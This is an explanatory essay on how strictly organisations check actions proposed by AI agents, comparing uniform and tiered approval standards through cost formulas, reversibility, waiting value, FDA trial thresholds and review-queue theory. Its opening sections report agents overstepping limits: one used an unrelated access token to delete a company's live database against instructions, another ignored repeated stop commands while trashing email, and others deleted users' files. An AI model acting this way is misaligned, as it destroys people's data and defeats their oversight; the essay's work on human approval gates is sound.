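# One approval standard or several: how strictly to check automated decisions that cannot be undone

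## What an approval standard is, and the two designs compared

An approval standard is an organisation's rule for deciding which actions need a check before they take effect. Requiring a second signature on a large cheque is an old example. Such rules matter more now because AI agents can propose actions much faster than anyone can read them. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and calling other services. An organisation can hold every action to a single standard, or it can check routine actions lightly and reserve strong checks for actions that cannot be undone.

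In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how it happened. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway, the company's hosting provider, a single command to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway's interface required no confirmation, and the volume's backups were stored in the volume itself. Crane could not undo the deletion, and the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars and the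 rental businesses had no record of who they were.

### From proposal to effect

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name an operation and its details. When the model writes "delete this volume", nothing is deleted until other software carries out the request, so a check can run before that happens.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a gate of this sort between an agent and its tools. When the agent connects to a tool, a language model labels the tool by what it can do, such as read, send, spend or delete. When the agent later proposes a call, the gate looks up the user's rule for that label and either forwards the call, holds it and asks the user, or blocks it. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. If no rule matches, or the labelling model has low confidence, the gate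 asks the user. In a larger organisation, held calls would go into a queue for reviewers, but each call would still be proposed, sorted and checked before it took effect.

With a gate like that and a rule of "ask before deleting", Crane would have seen a request to delete a volume and could have refused it. Instead, he had only written instructions telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, and the agent ran one anyway.

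Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had learned the same thing two months earlier. She told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explains that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. The agent started trashing her mail. She told it to stop three times from her phone, but it carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". Her rule was good, but it existed only as a sentence in a conversation. An approval standard has to work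 even when the agent loses or ignores that sentence.

(Mail in the trash is usually recoverable for a while, and Yue's post does not say whether she got hers back. Whether her agent did anything irreversible is therefore unclear, which turns out to be a common problem with the word.)

### One standard or several

The approval threshold is the level of estimated risk above which an action must pass a check before it takes effect. A uniform standard has one threshold and one kind of check for all actions. It is strict if nearly all actions need a check and lenient if few do.

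Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action by hand by default, but they can switch on full auto-approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users run about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, and that by 750 sessions the figure passes 40%. Anthropic interprets the increase as growing trust, but acknowledges that some of these users may just be changing a default that never suited them. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them have switched from approving actions beforehand to watching and intervening. That is reasonable for code edits, but it would not have helped Crane, who had nine seconds.

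A tiered standard sorts actions into classes and treats the classes differently. The tiers can differ in whether an action is checked at all, how strict the check is, and who does it. Imagine a shop whose agent handles customer accounts. Refunds under $20 go through without a check. Larger refunds go to a reviewer only when software estimates the chance of a mistake at above 5%. Every account deletion needs approval from two people. Cursor says it uses tiers of this kind for its coding agent. Lists of pre-approved commands and a sandbox (a walled-off environment where commands can do little damage) cover many actions, and an automated reviewer sees only a small share of them.

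A standard written in tiers can still work as a uniform one in practice. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Of this group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask". Five of the 18 actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically, but an average of 10.9 of the other 13 still prompted the person for approval. Most of this group had recreated the strict uniform standard. They also stopped less of the agent's overreach than the group that reviewed every action, mostly because they said yes when prompted.

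### Two kinds of mistake, and the wait

A check can fail in two ways. A missed error, or false negative, is a wrong action that passes. A false stop, or false positive, is a correct action that the check blocks or delays. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the check stops. A reviewer who sees 20 wrong actions and stops 15 has a catch rate of 75% and five missed errors.

A gate can eliminate missed errors by blocking everything, or false stops by passing everything. For a given check, moving the threshold mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other, and only a better check reduces both. So a claim that an approval system "caught 95% of bad actions" means very little without the number of good actions it held up.

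Delay is a drawback of review even when the reviewer approves the action. If a reviewer takes four hours to approve a correct refund, the customer waits four hours, and any longer job that the agent needed the refund to finish waits too. When only 1% of proposed actions are wrong, 99 out of every 100 that a strict standard holds are fine, so nearly all of the delay falls on actions that didn't need to be stopped.

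Waiting for approval can cause harm. For example, an agent might spot an intruder in a customer's account and ask permission to lock it. The lock is easy to undo, since staff can unlock the account in a minute. But while the request sits in the queue, the intruder remains active and may take things that can't be recovered.

### Reversibility is a matter of degree

Under an approval standard, an action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects in the time available with acceptable effort and expense. Whether an action meets this definition depends heavily on circumstances, as the PocketOS deletion shows.

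Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision. The same deletion through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately and could not be undone. Anyone sorting actions by name would have put both deletions in one tier, even though only one was reversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour window to the programming interface as well.

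Whether an action can be undone, and how hard that is, also depends on who is trying to undo it. Crane had no way to get the data back, so for three days the deletion was irreversible as far as he could tell. But Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive told Crane on 27 April that the company had recovered the data.

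An action that stays inside one organisation's systems is usually easier to reverse than one that outsiders have already relied on. An email to a customer is the clearest example of the second kind, because the sender no longer controls the copy. By the time Railway recovered the data, Crane had spent a day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the database did not undo the disruption at rental counters that Saturday morning.

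In two other reported deletions, whether the files could be recovered depended mainly on a backup. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and his current syllabus. Dropbox still had the files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer whose agent deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that could have rebuilt them. The developer had no remote copy. That story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it deserves some caution.

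Reversibility is also different from severity, which is how bad the error is while it stands. All four combinations occur:

| | Someone can undo it cheaply | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | An agent files an email in the wrong folder | An agent sends a customer a reminder with a misspelt name |
| **Severe** | A faulty update takes a shop's website down until engineers restore the previous version | An agent deletes the only copy of a company's records |

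The choice of tier should depend on the loss that remains after the best available undo. The misspelt reminder cannot be unsent, but the harm is too small to justify paying two people to prevent it. The faulty update can be reversed, but the shop does not recover the sales it lost during the outage. "Irreversible" is a useful shorthand for the remaining loss when that loss is large, but it is misleading when the loss is trivial.

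### How common irreversible actions are

The best available count comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, which sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. About 8,000 of those calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and about 73% of the full sample appeared to have a human involved in some way.

If accurate, these figures strongly support tiered standards, because an organisation can check irreversible actions thoroughly when they make up fewer than one in a hundred. But the figures are uncertain. Claude assigned the labels, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data, although they validated the labels against internal data where they could. In that validation Claude sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. A human who was involved did not necessarily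 approve the action, and the two percentages do not show whether the irreversible calls were the ones with a human involved. The 0.8% also includes some minor actions, since Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

The sample covers one provider. Nearly half of the calls come from software engineering, where an agent may make dozens of small file edits in a row, and each edit counts as a separate call. The share of calls that cannot be undone is probably higher for an agent that mostly writes to customers. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests.

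Anthropic saw each call in isolation, and this is the limit that matters most for approval design. If an agent deletes a backup, the deletion is reversible because the original still exists. If the agent then deletes the original, the data is destroyed, even though each call deleted only one file and neither looks alarming on its own.

Anthropic concludes from the study that rules requiring humans to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The 0.8% figure supports a weaker claim, that most approvals under a strict uniform standard would be for reversible actions.

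### Bezos's two kinds of decision

Managers had a version of this argument before agents existed. In his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015, Jeff Bezos separated Type 1 decisions, which he called "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible", from Type 2 decisions, which a company can reverse (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*, 2016). He compared them to one-way and two-way doors. He complained that large organisations drift into using the heavy Type 1 process for Type 2 decisions, and so become slow and timid and invent less (reprinted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*). In the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he said never to use one process for every decision.

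In a footnote to the 2015 letter, Bezos addressed the opposite mistake, writing that companies that habitually use the light process for Type 1 decisions go extinct before they get large. He acknowledged that this creates some survivorship bias in what anyone observes. The claim is an executive's maxim, and he offered no data for it. His Type 1 also combines "consequential" and "irreversible", so it is unclear how to classify the misspelt reminder and the faulty website update.

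### A running example

This comparison of the designs uses invented numbers. An organisation's agents propose 100 actions an hour, of which 98 are routine (frequent, with errors that are cheap to undo) and 2 are irreversible. Every action has a 1% chance of being wrong. A wrong routine action costs $50 to fix, and a wrong irreversible action costs $20,000. A reviewer earns $60 an hour and takes 30 seconds per review, so each review costs $0.50.

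With no checks, the organisation can expect about one routine error an hour and one irreversible error every 50 hours. The routine errors cost an average of $49 an hour (98 × 0.01 × $50) and the irreversible ones $400 an hour (2 × 0.01 × $20,000). So 2% of the actions account for 89% of the expected loss, and staff who looked only at how often errors occurred would spend almost all their time on the routine ones, which account for the other 11%.

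Several of these assumptions favour tiers. The example assumes that the irreversible actions are also the expensive ones, but the table above shows that this need not be true. It also assumes that the organisation knows which two actions are irreversible, whereas Crane did not know that his token could delete a volume. The irreversible share of 2% is higher than Anthropic's 0.8%, though of the same order. The error rate is the same for all actions for simplicity, but real agents may well be more reliable at actions they take 98 times an hour than at those they take twice an hour.

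## Where to set the threshold: the cost of an error against the cost of a check

In the running example, a review costs 50 cents and an irreversible error costs $20,000, so irreversible actions are clearly worth reviewing. It is harder to tell whether routine actions are too. A short formula can be used for both cases, comparing the loss a check prevents with the cost of the check.

### The rule, step by step

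Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, and L the loss if it is wrong and takes effect. Without a check, the organisation expects to lose p × L. For a routine action in the example, that is 0.01 × $50, or 50 cents.

A check stops only some wrong actions. If its catch rate is d, it prevents an expected loss of p × L × d. It also costs c, which covers the reviewer's time, the delay, and the trouble that follows when the reviewer stops an action that was fine. The organisation pays for the review whether or not anything was wrong. The check is therefore worth making when

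p × L × d > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the approval threshold:

p* = c / (d × L)

The organisation should check an action when its chance of being wrong is above the threshold p*. L is the loss that remains after the best available undo, so irreversibility raises it. If L is ten times larger, p* is one tenth as high. When delay causes large losses, c, the cost of a check, is higher, and so is p*.

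A worse check also raises the threshold, because a check that catches few errors is rarely worth doing. A higher threshold sends reviewers fewer actions, although the natural reaction when they miss errors is to send them more. If the check catches no errors (d = 0), no action is risky enough to justify it.

### The same rule in statistics

C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for programs that classify things, such as printed characters, and may refuse to answer when unsure. Statisticians call this the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out a version with two categories, in which a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c. The program answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and refuses in between. If c is 0.2, the program answers only when it is more than 80% sure.

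The program refuses when its chance of being wrong reaches c. This is the formula above with L and d both equal to 1, because the only penalty for refusing a case is c. An approval gate that hands an action to a reviewer uses the reject option, except that the reviewer can also be wrong.

Chow's rule uses the same cost of refusal, c, for every case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which each case has its own cost of refusal, and so its own threshold. A tiered standard is a cruder version of this, with one threshold for each of a few classes of cases.

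Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, gave a more general treatment. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a table with a cost for every combination of decision and truth, and picks the decision with the lowest expected cost. For an approval gate the table looks like this:

| | The action is right | The action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No check** | 0 | L |
| **Check** | c | c + (1 − d) × L |

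Checking costs an extra c when the action is right and saves d × L − c when it is wrong. The expected cost equals the expected saving when (1 − p) × c = p × (d × L − c), which again gives p = c / (d × L).

Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. So the bank should refuse a $20 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 34%, but a $5,000 payment if the chance is above about 2.3%.

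He also warns against measuring different outcomes from different baselines when estimating L. Suppose a manager charges $20,000 for every wrongful deletion that goes through and also credits the reviewer with $20,000 for every one she stops. This counts the same loss twice, so checks look twice as valuable as they are.

### What each standard costs in the example

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the wrong actions, so d is 0.5. The threshold for routine actions is $0.50 / (0.5 × $50), which is 2%. For irreversible actions it is $0.50 / (0.5 × $20,000), which is 0.005%. Every action in the example has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the organisation should let the routine ones through and check the irreversible ones.

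| What the organisation checks | Reviews | Routine errors | Irreversible errors | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $49 | $400 | $449 |
| Everything | $50 | $24.50 | $200 | $274.50 |
| Only irreversible actions | $1 | $49 | $200 | $250 |

The tiered standard costs $199 an hour less than checking nothing, but only $24.50 an hour less than checking everything. Someone who wants a strict uniform standard could reasonably pay the extra $24.50 for simplicity and for protection against putting an action in the wrong tier.

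Reviewing the two irreversible actions each hour costs $1 and prevents $200 of losses. Reviewing the other 98 actions costs $49 but prevents only $24.50. Chow expected a pattern like this from his work. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that errors fall as a system rejects more cases, but with diminishing returns, because the best candidates for rejection are rejected first.

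The tiered standard can save more over the strict one only by reducing delay or improving the checks. The table leaves out delay. If each review also adds 50 cents in delay costs, the strict standard costs $324.50 an hour and the tiered one $251. Actual delays depend on how busy the reviewers are, and can grow much faster than the number of reviews.

Better checks could matter more. Reviewing only the irreversible actions takes one minute of each hour instead of the 50 needed to review everything, which leaves time to check each one more carefully. Suppose the reviewer spends ten minutes on each irreversible action instead of 30 seconds, and her catch rate rises from 50% to 90%. Reviews now cost $20 an hour, the irreversible errors she misses cost $40, and the routine errors still cost $49. The total is $109, less than half the cost of either design with quick reviews. The 90% is made up,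 and we would need data to know whether people catch more when they review less, or whether a reviewer who reads 100 requests an hour can keep up even a 50% catch rate.

Supporters of a uniform standard could fairly reply that the formula is itself a single standard: check any action whose expected loss, p × L, is above c / d, which is $1 here. A routine action has an expected loss of 50 cents and an irreversible one has $200. An organisation that could estimate p and L for each action could apply this threshold to everything, without tiers. Most cannot, so they use the class of an action as a rough substitute for L. A uniform standard based only on p, such as "check anything more than 1% likely to be wrong", does badly because it treats a misfiled email and a deleted database alike.

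### When waiting is a check

Sometimes the easiest check is to wait, because more information about the action is already coming. Economists worked out when waiting is worthwhile by studying land and factories.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land now or later when development cannot be undone and the land's future value as wilderness is uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting. Claude Henry published on the same effect that year. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two approaches are formally equivalent.

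Pindyck (1990) gives an example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now gains $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected gain is $386 in today's money. The chance to wait is therefore worth $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

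The same arithmetic applies to an agent's request to delete an old archive. Suppose deleting it saves $600 in storage, but there is a 1% chance that some program still needs it and the deletion causes $20,000 of damage. A usage log due tomorrow will show whether anything reads the archive, and waiting a day costs $10. Deleting now has an expected value of $600 − $200, or $400. Waiting and then deleting only if the log is clean has an expected value of 0.99 × $600 − $10, or $584. Waiting is better by $184, even though deleting now also has a positive expected value.

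In general, the value of waiting before subtracting its cost is

E[max(act, don't act)] − max(E[act], E[don't act])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of choosing now on the averages. The difference is never negative. For the archive it is $594 − $400, or $194, so the organisation should wait if a day's delay costs less than that.

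The difference can easily be zero. If no log is due, tomorrow's decision is the same as today's and the organisation has spent $10 for nothing. Fisher makes this point about investment: postponing has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime. A compulsory 24-hour hold on deletions is useless if nobody checks anything during the hold. What the organisation learns must also be able to change the decision. If a wrong deletion caused only $300 of damage, deleting would be worthwhile even when some program needed the archive. And if staff can restore the archive cheaply, they can delete it today and put it back tomorrow if the log shows a problem.

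The original argument also depends on information arriving with time whether or not anyone acts, as Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value*. But some things can be learned only by trying, such as whether a new billing program works with real customers. In those cases waiting doesn't help, but a small trial might.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Doing nothing can also close off options. Pindyck's examples are a patent about to expire and a market with room for only one firm. The OECD notes in its account of cost-benefit analysis that both the spending on a policy and the benefits it would protect can be irreversible.

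In the earlier example, an agent spots a possible intruder in a customer's account and asks permission to lock it. If the alarm is right one time in ten, and an hour's wait for approval would give a real intruder time to copy records worth $20,000, the wait has an expected cost of $2,000. Locking out an innocent customer for the same hour might cost $20, so the agent should lock the account at once and let a person review the lock afterwards.

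An organisation has to compare how easily it could undo the effects of acting and of waiting. Pausing when unsure is good advice only when the effects of waiting would be easier to undo.

### One significance level for every drug

Drug approval is a large-scale example of a uniform standard where waiting can kill people. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it normally wants clinical trials in which an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. This limit is the significance level. Mistaking an ineffective drug for one that works is a Type I error, or a missed error in an approval system. Rejecting a drug that works is a Type II error, or a false stop.

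In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the standard 2.5% significance level with levels chosen to suit each disease. They put the best level at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the standard, and at 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

The working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), shows how the model works. A trial gives the drug to one group and a placebo or the existing treatment to another group of equal size. The drug is equally likely to have a fixed benefit or to have no benefit and harmful side effects. For each patient, the harm from approving a useless drug is that of its side effects, and the harm from rejecting a useful one is the severity of the disease. The trial can also do harm, because its patients may take a useless and harmful drug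 and, if the drug works, each extra participant delays it for everyone else. A computer then finds the trial size and approval cut-off that minimise the total expected harm.

They estimated each disease's severity from a 2010 study of disease in the United States, adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as the severity of side effects for every drug.

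| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The single standard of 2.5% is too strict for the 20 diseases in the working paper whose best level is higher and too lenient for the five whose best level is lower. Montazerhodjat and Lo add that medicine took the conventional numbers from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product by mistake has very different consequences.

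The most severe disease gets the most lenient standard here because, although the stakes are high on both sides, the larger risk for a patient with pancreatic cancer is going without a drug that works. A rule of "be strictest when the stakes are high" would get this backwards. An approval system for software could make the same mistake if it assigned tiers by how serious the subject sounded.

The exact levels deserve little weight. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% rather than 50%, the best level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Using the same side-effect cost for every drug is also a large simplification, because only the ratio of severity to side effects matters and drugs for deadly cancers may well be more toxic than average. Raising the cost for those drugs would narrow the gap between diseases. It is much safer to conclude that the best level rises with severity when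 side effects are the same, because this follows from the costs themselves.

The model also doesn't account for correcting a mistake later. A regulator could accept more wrong approvals if it could reliably find and withdraw the drugs that don't work. Experts quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, doubt that it can, so approval may be harder to reverse than it seems. The experts say that companies often delay the studies they owe after approval, design them poorly, or never finish them, and have little reason to look for evidence against a drug they already sell.

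The FDA has faster routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions to suggest that these routes used a different significance level, so the routes differed in speed and evidence but not in statistical threshold. That may be changing. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) lets a trial's success criteria be based on weighing benefits and risks instead of on the usual error rate, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. A commenter in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, welcomed the idea but found the passage on it short and generic.

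### If nobody knows p or L

Organisations rarely know the chance or cost of a disaster that has never happened to them, so a threshold based on those figures might be guesswork. Researchers who study the reject option have the same problem. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, and cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

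But the organisation needs to know only which side of the threshold an action falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes the same observation about Chow's rule: if 80% certainty is enough to answer, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. In the running example, a 50-cent review with a 50% catch rate pays for itself whenever p × L is above $1. The expected loss per irreversible action under different guesses is:

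| Chance of error (p) | L = $2,000 | L = $20,000 | L = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $2 | $20 | $200 |
| 0.01% | $0.20 | $2 | $20 |
| 0.001% | $0.02 | $0.20 | $2 |

Nine of the twelve combinations justify the review. With a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss, the review would still be worth doing even if the organisation had overestimated the expected loss by a factor of almost 200.

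It takes a long clean record to show that the error rate p is below the 0.005% threshold. By a standard rule of thumb, n actions in a row without an error give 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. The organisation would therefore need about 60,000 irreversible actions without an error, which would take more than three years at two an hour, day and night.

The decision about routine actions is much closer. Their expected loss is 50 cents against a threshold of $1, so an error rate of 3% instead of 1% would reverse it. Checking everything would then cost $323.50 an hour, less than the $348 for the tiered standard. This is the error rate that an organisation can measure. With 98 routine actions an hour, a 40-hour week produces about 39 errors at a rate of 1% and about 118 at 3%, a difference that is easy to see if someone finds and counts the errors.

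Not knowing the true chance of error matters more when the organisation has to decide how strong a check to buy. Moving from a 30-second review to a ten-minute one costs an extra $9.50 per action and raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points, so it pays only if the chance of error times the resulting loss (p × L) is above $23.75. At the original estimates of 1% and $20,000, p × L is $200, and the longer review is worth buying. If the true chance of error is 0.1%, the longer review prevents only an extra $8 of expected losses per action, which is less than it costs.

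An organisation that can't estimate L can start from the number of reviews it can carry out. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that caps the share of cases a program may refuse. Similarly, an organisation can rank actions from most to least worrying and review as many as it can, starting at the top. This needs only a sensible ranking. Elkan reports that one common type of classifier gives inaccurate probabilities but tends to rank cases correctly, so its ranking may be usable even when its probabilities are wrong.

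When a single loss could end an organisation, it should spend more on checking than the expected loss alone would justify. A 0.1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000, but a company with $50,000 in the bank would go out of business before better years could make up for the loss.

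## What each design does to delay and throughput

The cost of a check, c in the threshold formula, includes the delay it adds. That delay depends on how busy the reviewers are. When they are busy nearly all the time, a few extra requests can multiply everyone's wait.

### How a review queue behaves

The arrival rate of a review queue, λ (lambda), is the number of requests that come in per hour. The service rate, μ (mu), is the number a reviewer can decide per hour if she never runs out of work. Utilisation, λ/μ, is the share of her time that incoming requests take up.

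Requests have to wait even when utilisation is well below 100%, because they arrive irregularly. A reviewer may sit idle for two minutes and then get four requests at once, and she can't use the idle minutes to get ahead. The simplest model has one reviewer who takes requests in order. The requests arrive at random, and the reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from request to decision is then

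1 / (μ − λ)

In the running example, agents propose 100 actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds on average, so μ is 120. If the reviewer checks everything, the average time to a decision is 1/20 of an hour, or 3 minutes, of which the review itself takes only 30 seconds. The table shows the results at other volumes. Its last column is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time, using Little's law.

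| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes | 23 |
| 119 | 99% | 60 minutes | 119 |

A 15% rise in volume, from 100 to 115, quadruples the delay. At 120 or more, the queue grows without limit.

Each extra request also makes the others wait longer. Going from 100 to 101 requests an hour adds about 19 minutes of total delay, only 3 of which fall on the extra request. Going from 115 to 116 adds six hours. So c rises steeply with load, and the approval threshold should rise with it. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models a team that checks AI output, likewise concludes that reviewers should let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked when their attention is scarce.

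This affects routine actions much more than irreversible ones. Reviewing a routine action was not worth its cost even before counting the delay. Reviewing an irreversible one prevents $100 of expected losses, so c can rise a lot before the review stops being worthwhile.

### The same reviewer under a tiered standard

Suppose a tiered standard sends the reviewer 10 actions an hour. Two are irreversible, and the other eight reach her because the sorting rule is cautious. She averages 3 minutes on each, so μ is 20 and the average time to a decision is 1/(20 − 10) of an hour, or 6 minutes. The other 90 actions go ahead without her, perhaps after an automated check that takes a second or two.

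| | Check everything for 30 seconds | Check 10 in 100 for 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer time per hour** | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| **Delay for a checked action** | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| **Average delay over all 100 actions** | 3 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| **Delay for a checked action if volume rises 15%** | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| **Most actions per hour the design can handle** | Just under 120 | Just under 200 |

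The irreversible actions wait twice as long as before, which matters if one is urgent. But each gets six times as much of the reviewer's attention, and the reviewer still has half of each hour free.

The last row shows the limit on throughput. Under the strict standard, an organisation cannot get more than 120 actions an hour by buying more agents, because each action needs 30 seconds of the same person's time. The tiered limit of 200 holds only while the rule sends one action in ten to review. If it sent 18 of the 100, the average delay would be 30 minutes, and at 20 the queue would grow indefinitely. The reviewer could not give all ten actions the ten-minute review from the earlier cost comparison, since that would take 100 minutes of work every hour. If only the two irreversible actions went to review, each could have ten minutes, with an average delay of 15 minutes.

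### Reviewing irreversible actions first

An organisation might prefer to keep checking everything and move irreversible actions to the front of the queue. This affects delay very differently from a tiered standard, though the two sound similar.

Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the waiting times for queues of this kind, such as urgent and routine messages sharing a crowded communication channel. Let a be the share of the reviewer's time that irreversible actions take up, and b the share that routine actions take up. Let R be the average time left on the review in progress when a new request arrives, counting it as zero if the reviewer is free. If she always finishes the review she is on, the average waits are

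irreversible: R / (1 − a)

routine: R / ((1 − a) × (1 − a − b))

Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the waiting times step by step. An irreversible request waits for the current review to finish, and then for any irreversible requests already in the queue. A routine request also waits for the routine requests ahead of it and for any irreversible requests that arrive while it waits, since those go first.

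In the running example a is 2/120 and b is 98/120. The reviewer is busy 83% of the time and then has an average of 30 seconds left, so R is 25 seconds, or 0.42 minutes. Irreversible actions wait about 0.42 minutes and routine ones about 2.54. Without priority, every action waits 2.5 minutes. (These figures leave out the review itself, which adds half a minute to each.)

The two irreversible actions each hour save a little over 4 minutes of waiting between them. The 98 routine actions each wait 2.5 seconds longer, which also adds up to a little over 4 minutes. The totals match because of a law that Kleinrock (1965) proved in *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines*. If each class's average wait is multiplied by the share of the reviewer's time that the class takes up, the sum across classes is the same whatever order the reviewer works in.

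Swapping two neighbouring requests in the queue doesn't change the reviewer's total work. The request that moves back waits longer by the length of the other's review, and the one that moves forward waits less by the length of the review of the request it passed. These changes cancel if the reviews are equally long. Otherwise, they cancel once each request's wait is multiplied by the length of its own review.

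Doing short reviews first can reduce the simple average wait. Virtamo's example is a photocopier, where someone with one page usually goes ahead of someone copying a whole report. But irreversible actions deserve the long reviews. If the organisation still checks everything but spends 3 minutes on each of the two irreversible actions, utilisation rises from 83% to 92%, and the average wait rises from 2.5 minutes to 8.5. Putting the irreversible actions first reduces their wait to 0.8 minutes but raises the wait for routine ones to 9.4. To make time for careful reviews of a few actions, the organisation has to stop reviewing some of the others.

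Priority is most useful when the queue is overloaded. At 130 actions an hour, a reviewer who can handle 120 falls behind by 10 every hour. With priority, that whole backlog is routine, and irreversible actions still wait only about half a minute. (Cobham's original paper claimed that his formula also held under permanent overload. In *Letter to the Editor—Priority Assignment—A Correction* (1955) he withdrew the claim.)

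### What the simple model leaves out

Agents often propose actions in bursts. An agent that starts a clean-up job might propose 40 deletions within a second. At 30 seconds per review, the last deletion gets its decision 20 minutes later, even if the queue was empty beforehand.

Reviewers' working hours also limit throughput and add delay. If the agents run all day and night and one reviewer works from nine to six, the strict standard produces 2,400 requests a day and she can decide only 1,080. She can't keep up under the tiered standard either, because its 240 requests take 12 hours to review and she works nine. If only the two irreversible actions an hour needed review, they would take less than two and a half hours of her day, but an action proposed just after six would still wait 15 hours.

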